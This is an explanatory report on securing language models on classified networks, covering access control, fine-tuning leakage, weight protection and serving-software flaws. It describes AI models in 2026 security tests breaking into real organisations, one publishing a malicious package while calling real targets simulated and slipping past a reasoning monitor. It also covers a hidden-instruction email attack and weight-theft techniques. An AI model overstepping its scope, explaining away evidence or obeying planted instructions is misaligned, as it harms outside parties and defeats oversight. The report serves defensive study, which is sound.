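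Isolating a network does little to stop theft by people who are authorised to use it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army analyst with a valid clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet and carried them out on discs. A language model could make a similar theft easier by finding and condensing the valuable material first. To counter this threat, the SL5 draft calls for closer monitoring of staff as their access grows, and requires two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times.

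A hostile document, such as the intercepted email with the hidden instruction, is also already inside the network when it does harm. The search program can paste it from the document store into a prompt months after it arrived, when no one remembers where it came from. The air gap prevents the model from sending secrets to the email's author, but the instruction can still distort a summary.

These checks also delay updates. A fix for a flaw in the serving software must pass the same checks as the original installation, and until it is installed, anyone inside the network can exploit the flaw. The model falls behind too. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado. The more thoroughly an owner inspects what comes in, the older the software it runs, and nobody has a formula for balancing the two.

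### The test environments of 2026 that were not closed

An air gap can also fail because the system was never isolated in the first place. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into the systems of real outside organisations. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester asks a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test environments should have prevented the models from reaching outside systems.

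OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas the Meta and Anthropic cases came from configuration errors, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In those cases, nothing was blocking the route to the internet. An environment where only software blocks that route is weaker than one with no route at all.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Neither company checked every path to the internet before the tests began or watched the logs as the tests ran. The earliest incident that Anthropic has found dates from January 2026, but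 it discovered none of them until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

Irregular was also the tester in the other two companies' cases. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that Irregular described Meta's incident as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular specialises in this kind of testing, and its chief technology officer contributed to the SL5 draft, but this expertise evidently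 did not prevent two organisations from misunderstanding each other about whether a connection was open.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies, according to Sabin. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents of its own, three of them in depth. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, since it had the fictional target's name and was reachable. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. It may have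 stopped by luck, because it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of them as such in its reasoning.

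Researchers also replayed the run with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model said the target might be real in about 88% of these replays when it was about to commit to its plan, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. Telling the model bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about which systems were in scope worked best when they were recent. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its input, and in 40% if three of its own turns came after it.

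Anthropic changed its account because of these results. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it said that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote, and that the models had read evidence in a biased way and pursued tasks recklessly. The replays are artificial, and Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to score them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but these limitations are less likely to explain the large gap between 79% and 1%. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

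Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and in that sense isolation protects an owner whatever the model is inclined to do. When isolation failed, though, the amount of harm depended mainly on the model's behaviour, because the testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute is weaker evidence about isolation because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, the testers there had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

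A secret military network is far better separated than a contractor's test environment, but the original mistake could still occur wherever a model developer, a cloud operator and a ministry each assume that one of the others has closed a connection. An agent that summarises shipping reports has no instructions to attack anyone, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but an agent for military hacking would have such instructions. One named person should be responsible for testing the boundary, and should repeat the test after every change. Relying on the model to notice a gap would be unwise. Telling a model that it is on a sealed network may even make it more likely to explain away signs that it isn't, and those explanations can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed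 the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

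## Controlling which users and which data a model can bring together

Everyone with a login on a classified network has a clearance, but nobody has a need-to-know for everything on it. The network needs internal controls to keep an analyst who follows Baltic shipping out of the missile files, because an air gap does not do this. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind such controls in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share the same expensive computers. The theory is harder to apply to language models, because a model blends everything in its prompt into one answer and its training documents into its weights.

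### The reference monitor

The Air Force had mostly kept secrets apart by running separate computers, or by clearing every user of a computer for the most sensitive information on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that secure sharing might cut the cost of running classified systems by 20 to 40%. The obstacle was the malicious user, someone with a legitimate login who writes a program to get around the controls. Every known team that had tried to break into such systems as a test had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure.

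The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Programs have no way to reach anything without going through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

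Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how commercial systems fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

A language model is a much worse candidate for the monitor, because it has billions of numbers that nobody can check one by one and text in its prompt can change what it does. The monitor therefore has to sit between the model and the documents. Anderson thought that even the computers of 1972 could support a secure query system if the monitor checked every reference to the database and users could only ask questions, not write programs. An assistant that searches documents and answers questions is fairly close to that,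 unless the model can run code.

### Labels and how to combine them

A reference monitor also needs rules to enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the best-known set, in a mathematical model of the Defense Department's own policy. Each user and each document has a label (L, C), where L is a classification level and C is a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

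(L1, C1) dominates (L2, C2) when L1 ≥ L2 and C1 ⊇ C2.

The model has two main rules. Under "no reading up", a user can read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's. Under "no writing down", a user can write only to a file whose label dominates the label at which the user is working. The second rule stops a hostile program or a careless person from copying a secret into a file that anyone can open.

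Material drawn from several sources takes their least upper bound, which is the lowest label that dominates all of them. For two sources it is:

(the higher of L1 and L2, C1 ∪ C2).

Suppose a top secret network holds three documents about a port, two of which belong to compartments with the invented names HERON and OSPREY.

| Document | Label | Can an analyst with the label (Top Secret, {HERON}) read it? |
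|---|---|---|
| The port's log of arrivals | (Secret, {}) | Yes |
| Intercepted emails from a shipping agent | (Top Secret, {HERON}) | Yes |
| Readings from a new underwater sensor | (Secret, {OSPREY}) | No |

The analyst's level is higher than the sensor report requires, but the analyst still can't read the report without the OSPREY compartment. An answer based on the log and the emails gets the label (Top Secret, {HERON}), so the analyst can read it. If the sensor report is also in the prompt, the label becomes (Top Secret, {HERON, OSPREY}) and the analyst can't read the answer.

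The label has to cover everything in the prompt, even passages the answer doesn't seem to use, because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced a model's wording. If the analyst asks when a ship docked and the model copies the date from the log, the answer is still labelled (Top Secret, {HERON}) as long as the emails were in the prompt. The analyst would then need a review before pasting that date into a secret report. Over time, material ends up with higher labels than it needs. The analyst can avoid some of this by working at a lower label, so that the search finds only the log.

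Labels set only the minimum requirement for access, because need-to-know can be narrower than a compartment. The monitor also has to check any list of named readers attached to a document.

### Checking permission before retrieval

In an installation that searches a document store, the reference monitor belongs in the search program, where it works as follows:

1. It identifies the user from the login, never from anything written in the question.
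2. It looks up the user's label and the lists that name them.
3. It excludes every passage that the user may not read.
4. It ranks the remaining passages by relevance and pastes the best ones into the prompt.
5. It gives the answer the least upper bound of the labels on the question and all the passages.

The system should exclude forbidden passages before it ranks the rest. If it first picks the ten most relevant passages and then deletes the forbidden ones, the analyst may be left with two, even though plenty of useful passages were further down the list. The shortfall also hints that relevant material is being withheld. The very existence of some programmes is secret, and even an "access denied" message gives something away, so the safest system answers as if the hidden documents did not exist.

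The index needs an up-to-date copy of each document's label and reader list. If an official removes someone from a compartment on Monday but the index doesn't update until Friday, that person can keep reading the compartment's documents until then.

In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, Collins (2026) cites Ron Wilcom, a contractor's executive, who recommends a single index with strict filtering rather than separate stores for each group. Wilcom says separate stores lose context and are complicated to run. However, they are safer in one respect, because a faulty filter on a single index can expose everything in it. According to Collins, the Air Force wants to go further and hold several classification levels in one system. That would make security more dependent on the filter, since much of the separation between levels now comes from keeping them on separate networks.

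Commercial designs often add conditions that Bell and LaPadula's labels do not cover. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, would also check the purpose of a request and whether a time-limited permission has expired. It would record the reason for each decision to allow, deny or redact, which would help auditors.

Checking only the permissions of the person who asks is not always enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an assistant that drafts emails. Bob sends Alice a message asking her to suggest a day to meet. The message also contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose the date with that number. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds a figure of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and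 sends it, and Bob learns the figure from the date. A check on Alice's permissions would not have stopped this, because she was allowed to see the figure.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft would therefore let the assistant use a document only if everyone who will receive the result may read it. On a classified network, Bob might be a colleague outside HERON. The same check has to cover anything an agent sends or saves. The proposal lets Alice approve an exception, but a classified network would have to drop that option because an analyst has no authority to admit a colleague to a compartment. The method also depends on correct permission lists, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that real lists change and contain mistakes.

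### Telling the model to withhold

A simpler approach is to put everything in the prompt and tell the model what each user may know. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERMIT* on a dataset of about 16,000 hospital-management documents. They defined four jobs, such as doctor and accountant, with four levels of permission each. They gave two models questions along with the relevant records, and counted how often an answer disclosed something above the user's level.

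| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal calculations | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method. They found that stating a user's permissions shifts the numbers a model computes while reading, in a fairly consistent direction for each permission. Their software learns those directions and applies the shift that matches the user's permissions while the model writes. With this method, Llama's answers were about as accurate as with written rules. The researchers also tried hostile prompts, including one that told the model to pretend the user was an administrator. On these prompts, Llama leaked in 14.0% of cases with written rules and in 1.0% with the shift.

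These are good results, but a low rate of leaks per question still adds up. If a model withholds correctly 99% of the time, and its failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak in 100 questions is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%.

The same formula gives the figures below.

| Leaks per question | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
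| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real questions are not independent. The table is too pessimistic for an honest analyst, most of whose questions are unrelated to restricted material, and probably too optimistic for an insider who learns from each refusal and rewords the request. Even after 1,000 trials without a leak, a true leak rate of up to about 0.3% is plausible, and that rate gives a 26% chance of at least one leak in 100 questions.

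The two models are small and date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 probably follow written rules better. But they would have to break the rules many hundreds of times less often to make the risk negligible over the questions a busy office asks in a year. A filter in front of the search program can also fail, through a bug or a wrong label, but its failures can be reproduced, so engineers can find and fix them. No wording of a question will extract a document that never reached the model. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend their method as an addition to ordinary access control.

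Developers can also train a model to withhold information that a user's role doesn't permit them to see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes training two models on database questions, each paired with a user's role. About half of the examples taught the model to write the database query, and the rest taught it to reply "Access Denied". The database can check the user's permissions again before it runs the query, but this second check can't stop a model from revealing a secret that is already in its prompt.

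An instruction to withhold information is a rule on the model's behaviour used for security. If the department relies on such an instruction, retraining the model to refuse less may also change what each analyst can learn from it. A filter outside the model lets the department change what the model refuses and still control which documents each analyst can reach.

### Fine-tuning on classified documents

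Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of documents, for example to teach it an agency's vocabulary and report formats. Afterwards, a filter can't withhold particular documents from particular users, because each document slightly changes weights that the other documents also change, and the model contains no record of which document changed what. Any answer might therefore depend on any of the documents.

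For this reason, a fine-tuned model's label has to be the least upper bound of the labels on all its training data. A model trained on the three port documents is labelled (Top Secret, {HERON, OSPREY}), so the analyst from the example can't use it at all, not even to ask about the arrivals log. An agency that trains one model on documents from twenty compartments may find that almost nobody is allowed to use it.

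*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) provides some evidence that enough details survive training to justify this caution. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned five small models on texts that included rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, using 5,000 examples from each collection. They trained one version on the original text and another on text in which software had masked the personal details, then attacked both.

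One attack took a passage with a name removed, tested 50 candidate names, and picked the one to which the model gave the highest likelihood. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. For court rulings, the attack on Google's Gemma-2-2B succeeded 65.8% of the time with the original text and 6.3% with the masked text. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52.6% and 7.5%.

The other attack searched text generated by the models for personal details from the training data. Four of the five models reproduced 6 to 9% of the details in the original rulings, but about 1% or less after masking. Masking worked less well on restaurant and shop reviews, where Qwen3-8B's rate fell only from 4.8% to 2.1%.

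Gemma did worst in the first attack but reproduced none of the details from the rulings in the second. An official who tested it by asking for secrets would have concluded that it had learned none. The experiment tested small models on personal details and trained them with ten passes over the data, which makes memorising more likely. The percentages may therefore not carry over to a large model trained on intelligence reports, but they are high enough to justify giving a tuned model the same label as its training data.

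Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε. Roughly, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. Bhatt and colleagues object that sensitive information in an organisation is usually spread over many related records. With the same ε, the limit for 100 related documents is e^100, which is too high to protect them in practice. Adding enough noise to fix this would leave the model of little use.

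Bhatt and colleagues instead propose a strict rule that people may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. This matches the label arithmetic, including the lists of named readers. The hard part is choosing a set of documents and a set of people so that every person may read every document, a pairing mathematicians call a biclique.

For example, suppose all 50 analysts in an office can read 1,000 reports, and ten of them can also read another 400. A model trained on the 1,000 reports could serve all 50 analysts, which gives 50,000 permitted pairs of reader and report. A model trained on all 1,400 reports could serve only ten analysts, which gives 14,000. A program that maximises the number of pairs would select the first model, even if the 400 restricted reports were the reason for training one.

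Finding the largest biclique is computationally hard in general, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each distinct permission list as a possible group of users, collect all the documents the whole group can read, and add anyone else who can read them all. Microsoft sells a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a service that fine-tunes models on a customer's documents.

### Separate models and separate adapters

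An agency that wants models to learn from restricted documents can train a separate model for each compartment. This is the easiest arrangement to understand, but every compartment adds another full set of weights to store, run and update.

An agency could train and store fewer weights by using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while the original model stays fixed. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so that the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B and A together have 2 × 64 × 4,096, or about 524,000 numbers, which is 3% as many. The agency could keep one shared model and load the HERON adapter only for people in HERON.

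Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tested this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They divided five public datasets into three to ten domains, standing in for compartments, and trained an adapter for each domain. To check the separation, they tried to identify the active adapter from the model's output probabilities. In most tests they scored close to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also tested a version that relied on instructions in the prompt and found it ineffective.

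The high scores show that the software switched adapters correctly and that each adapter holds a good deal of its own domain's data. Security comes from the ordinary software that identifies the user and chooses the adapter, and Jayaraman and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with this software.

Serving people who belong to several compartments is harder. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of serving someone with access to two domains. They measured how much more accurately the model answered a domain's questions with the right adapters than with the wrong ones. A larger gap means that the user benefits more from their access. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of short factual questions.

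| Method | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| Run both adapters and average their effects | 0.20 |
| Merge the two adapters into one | 0.18 |
| Train a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 |

Training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best and continued to work with more domains, whereas running adapters together failed badly with more than two. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,023 with ten compartments. Far fewer would occur among real staff, but each of those needs its own adapter, and new documents in one compartment mean retraining every adapter that includes it. *PermDoRA* (2026) considers running the adapters separately and averaging their scores, which avoids merging them, but the running time then rises in proportion to the number of domains. Jayaraman and colleagues say their approach does not yet suit more than a handful of domains,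 or deep, overlapping hierarchies.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy put the choice of adapter inside the model's own software. Each request starts with a secret key, stored as a single token, which a small neural network uses to pick the adapter. In their tests, it picked correctly every time. The network takes only the first token as input, so nothing later in the prompt can influence it, and engineers can test every possible first token. This suggests that it can meet Anderson's third requirement despite being a neural network. A stolen key still works until someone revokes it. A plain lookup table outside the model would do the same job and be easier to check.

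Others have tried to divide the knowledge inside a single model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general abilities without damaging the model. This is a strong objection to separating knowledge in a model already trained on mixed data, but a weaker one to using adapters, because the restricted data never enters the shared weights.

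| | Separate models | Separate adapters | Filtering before retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People who may read all of a model's training documents | People who may read all of an adapter's training documents | Anyone on the system, with only the passages they may read |
| Adding a compartment | Train another full model | Train an adapter for each combination in use | Label the documents |
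| Removing a document | Retrain the model | Retrain every adapter that used it | Delete it from the store and index |
| A mistake exposes | What the wrong model learned | What the wrong adapter learned | The passages that the filter wrongly admits |

Filtering is the best starting point for most offices, since permissions and documents change all the time. It doesn't add any knowledge to the model, though, and Bhatt and colleagues think fine-tuning is better at giving a model an organisation's specialist knowledge. An agency can combine the two by fine-tuning on documents that all intended users may read and leaving restricted documents to the search program.

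### Conversation memory and caches

Data can also pass between users, or between one user's tasks, through what the system stores. Because the prompt includes the earlier turns, a conversation's label can rise but not fall. If an analyst asks about the HERON emails, every later answer in that conversation will be labelled HERON, unless they start a new conversation without the old turns.

Some assistants also save notes about a user for later conversations. A note that an analyst is interested in a certain ship needs the HERON label if it came from HERON material. The system has to check the analyst's access against that label every time it uses the note, because the analyst may have left the compartment since it was saved.

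Caches, the intermediate results that serving software keeps to save work, are harder to notice. A prompt that opens with the same text as a recent one may get a slightly faster answer. An analyst without access to the OSPREY compartment could send the likely opening of an OSPREY report, time the reply, and learn whether a colleague had recently been working with it, even though no text leaks.

Security researchers call a system noninterfering if nothing a less-cleared user can observe depends on what more-cleared users do. This strict standard is difficult to meet fully on shared processors, because one user's heavy job can slow everyone else's. Keeping a separate cache for each security label closes the most obvious route for leaks, but means repeating some calculations.

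### Aggregation

Combining labels does not account for secrets that unclassified records reveal only when put together, and none of these measures solves that problem. For example, a naval base might have three unclassified records showing a large food delivery, a block of cancelled leave, and a rush of dental appointments for one ship's crew. Together they suggest that the ship is about to leave for a long time, and the date may be secret. But the least upper bound of three unclassified labels is unclassified, so every check passes. Security officials call this problem aggregation. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items when the combination reveals something further that needs protection.

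Officials can control the combinations of documents they think of, but there are too many to review them all. A store of 1,000 documents contains about 166 million different sets of three. The old safeguard was largely that nobody had time to read everything and make the connections. A language model with a good search program makes that much quicker, and analysts often use the model to make such connections.

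An agency can write rules for combinations it already knows are dangerous, limit how many records one person can draw on, or send broad summaries to a reviewer. It could also have another model judge whether an answer reveals more than its sources do. That model would miss some cases, and the chance of a miss would grow as a user asked more questions. It may still be the best available check on aggregation, because a filter that checks documents one at a time cannot detect a secret that no single document contains.

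### Letting AI assign the labels

Every filter also depends on someone labelling the documents correctly. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI for this labelling, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Within six months the department is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. These decisions first establish that information needs protection, and the department has reserved them for specially designated officials.

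The department has good reasons to want help. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of such officials using dated software, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of some 140 million paper pages. Feinberg's memo says incorrect classification keeps data from people who need it.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce such errors but could also make new ones faster. Wallin also raised the problem of aggregation, in which an adversary can piece together more information as the department declassifies more individual items. The adversary can also use a language model to piece them together.

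If software labels the documents, a strict filter will rely on labels that are right only most of the time. An error rate of 1% over the paper backlog would put wrong markings on 1.4 million pages, and the filter would enforce all of them. People make mistakes too, and the August notice suggests that they make many, so the software might still be an improvement. The trial needs to count labels that are too high separately from those that are too low. Someone who needs a document but can't see it because its label is too high may complain. When a label is too low, the document appears in other people's search results, and they have no reason to report it.

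## Protecting the weights, the serving software and the supply chain

An attacker who takes over the server running the model can read every user's prompts from memory, copy the weights, or replace them with altered ones. A filter that controls which documents reach the model does not prevent this. Engineers therefore also have to harden the weight files, the serving software and the machines, and check what suppliers delivered before analysts began using the system.

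### Encrypting the weights

Encrypting the weights on disk is relatively easy, as long as engineers keep the key in a separate hardware module. But the serving software has to decrypt the weights into memory to use them, and they stay readable there while the model runs, so an administrator of the machine could copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during this period by holding them in a region of memory that the processor keeps encrypted. Before handing over the decryption key, the owner of the weights needs proof that a distant machine really has this protection switched on. The proof is called attestation, and in simplified form it works like this:

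1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each processor at the factory.
2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of protected software and stores the hashes where that software can't change them.
3. The owner of the weights sends the machine a random number.
4. The machine signs the hashes together with that number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The owner checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hashes against a list of approved software.
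6. If everything matches, the owner sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected region can open.

On a classified network, the machine can't reach the vendor, so a key server inside the boundary has to do the owner's part. Staff also have to carry in the chip maker's certificates and its lists of cancelled keys, which the checking software would normally download. A valid report shows that approved software is running on a genuine chip. The software may still have flaws, and the report doesn't identify the model unless engineers included the weight files in the hashes.

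Whoever controls the key server can also refuse to release the key. If the vendor has to approve each release, it can stop the model from restarting, so this protection against theft also gives the vendor a way to enforce its usage policy. If the government controls the key server, the vendor loses that power and has to trust the government with a usable copy.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues broke this protection with a device built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the Intel and AMD server processors the researchers attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore note the ciphertext for each value in a known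 calculation and recognise it when it appears again. They used this to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine.

With that key, an attacker can forge attestation reports for a computer that has no protection at all. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads unprotected. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's design depends on a protected virtual machine on the ordinary processor to configure the AI chip. *TEE.fail* therefore undermined Nvidia's protection without breaking its chips.

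Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, also used a device in the memory slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the repeatable encryption, which only new hardware can fix. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. AMD rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it does not promise protection against physical attacks.

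For a classified installation, the danger depends on who can open the case. *TEE Anchor* points out that closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better because somebody has to install the device by hand, which a foreign spy would find difficult in a secure government building. The vendor is less well protected against the government itself, since the guards work for the government and any intelligence service can afford the equipment. The vendor could release its key only to specific processors in places it trusts, a defence that Chuang and colleagues discuss. A signing key stolen from a machine elsewhere would then be useless.

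The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for AI chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. It also cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the ordinary processor from the trusted part of the system.

### Two-person access and a limit on outgoing data

Two-person access means that no single employee can copy or decrypt the weights. A written rule depends on people obeying it, so Thiergart and colleagues want software or cryptography to enforce two-person access. One simple method splits the key K using a random number R of the same length. One officer holds R and the other holds K ⊕ R, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Each officer's number looks random by itself, but combining them recovers the key, since (K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K.

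When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and a preliminary limit on outgoing data. The limit works because weights are so large. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts the logic, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. For a one-terabyte model and a limit of one gigabyte a day:

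- 1 terabyte = 1,000 gigabytes
- 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years

By then the model would probably be worth little. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside.

A thief can steal weights faster by compressing them first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observed that ordinary compression must leave a model ready to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about one-sixteenth of its size. After repair, its score on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower than before compression. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

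The less time a theft takes, the less likely the defender is to notice it. If the defender has a fixed probability p of detecting it each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The last column below uses p = 1%.

| Compression | Data to copy | Days at 1 gigabyte a day | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 16 times | 62.5 GB | 63 | 53% |
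| 100 times | 10 GB | 10 | 90% |

The table probably overstates how much compression would help a thief. The ratio of 16 is relative to weights stored at two bytes per parameter. A terabyte of weights already stored at one byte per parameter would shrink only about eight times, so stealing it would take 125 days. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse in a similar test. It scored 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, compared with roughly 70% for the original, although the researchers gave it far less repair training. They extrapolated the ratio of 100 from how accurately they could reconstruct the weights of bigger models. Still, an owner who wants 1,000 days of protection should base the limit on the compressed size.

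An intruder can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, for example through the choice between two equally suitable words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose using a separate, trusted server to catch this. The server takes the same prompt and random seed, which together should determine the model's choice of words, and checks whether the answer matches. Some data can still be hidden because processors round numbers slightly differently. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method limited this hidden data to under 0.5% of the traffic. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

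None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out. Brown and colleagues assume the thief can't plug in a drive, but a drive that fits in a briefcase can hold an entire model. The owner still needs locked ports, searches at the door and a second person in the room.

### Serving software

A weight file should contain only numbers, but for years developers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's general-purpose format. A pickle file is a set of instructions for rebuilding data, and those instructions can include running any command. Just opening a malicious file can give its author control of the server. The safetensors format, from the AI company Hugging Face, has no such instructions. It lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A department can refuse pickle files at the network boundary, but it also has to check for program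 code delivered with the weights, since some models need their own code to run.

Engineers usually run the serving software in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from the rest of the machine. A minimal container has no command shell, compiler or software installer, so an intruder who breaks in has few tools to use. The container should also run without administrator rights and be unable to change its own program files.

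Several flaws published in 2025 and 2026 were in features that many installations could restrict or remove:

- In *ShadowMQ* (2025), the security company Oligo traced one mistake through serving software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and through the popular open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. They accepted pickle data over a channel meant for their own processes, so anyone who could reach that channel could run commands. The mistake had spread because developers copied code from one project to another.
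- In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in Nvidia's Triton server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory. A feature for sharing memory with users then accepted that name, which let an attacker without a login read and alter the area and go on to take over the server.
- A vLLM flaw published in early 2026, CVE-2026-22778, let an attacker take over a server by sending it a link to a hostile video. It affected only servers running models that accept video.

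An air gap stops outsiders from exploiting the first two flaws, because an attacker has to reach the server. It helps less against flaws in how software reads content, since a malicious file can arrive with the day's documents. If analysts need only text, engineers should remove the code that reads images and video. They should also restrict the internal channels to the machines that share the work.

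### Late patches and failed patches

Fixing a flaw in serving software usually takes longer on a closed network than on a connected server, where an administrator can often install a fix within hours. Someone has to notice the announcement on another computer, check whether the installed version has the flaw, and fetch the fix with any newer libraries it needs. If the installed version is a year old, the fix may exist only for the current one, so staff have to bring in a full upgrade. After the usual inspection and tests, they have to schedule a restart. New serving software can also change a model's answers slightly, so testers may have to repeat their accuracy checks.

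Attackers can move much faster. SANS's *SEC536* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that the company fixed in July 2026. In August researchers published a working attack, and within 24 hours others saw it used against their decoy servers. The number of fixes is growing too. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, as AI tools made flaws quicker and cheaper to find.

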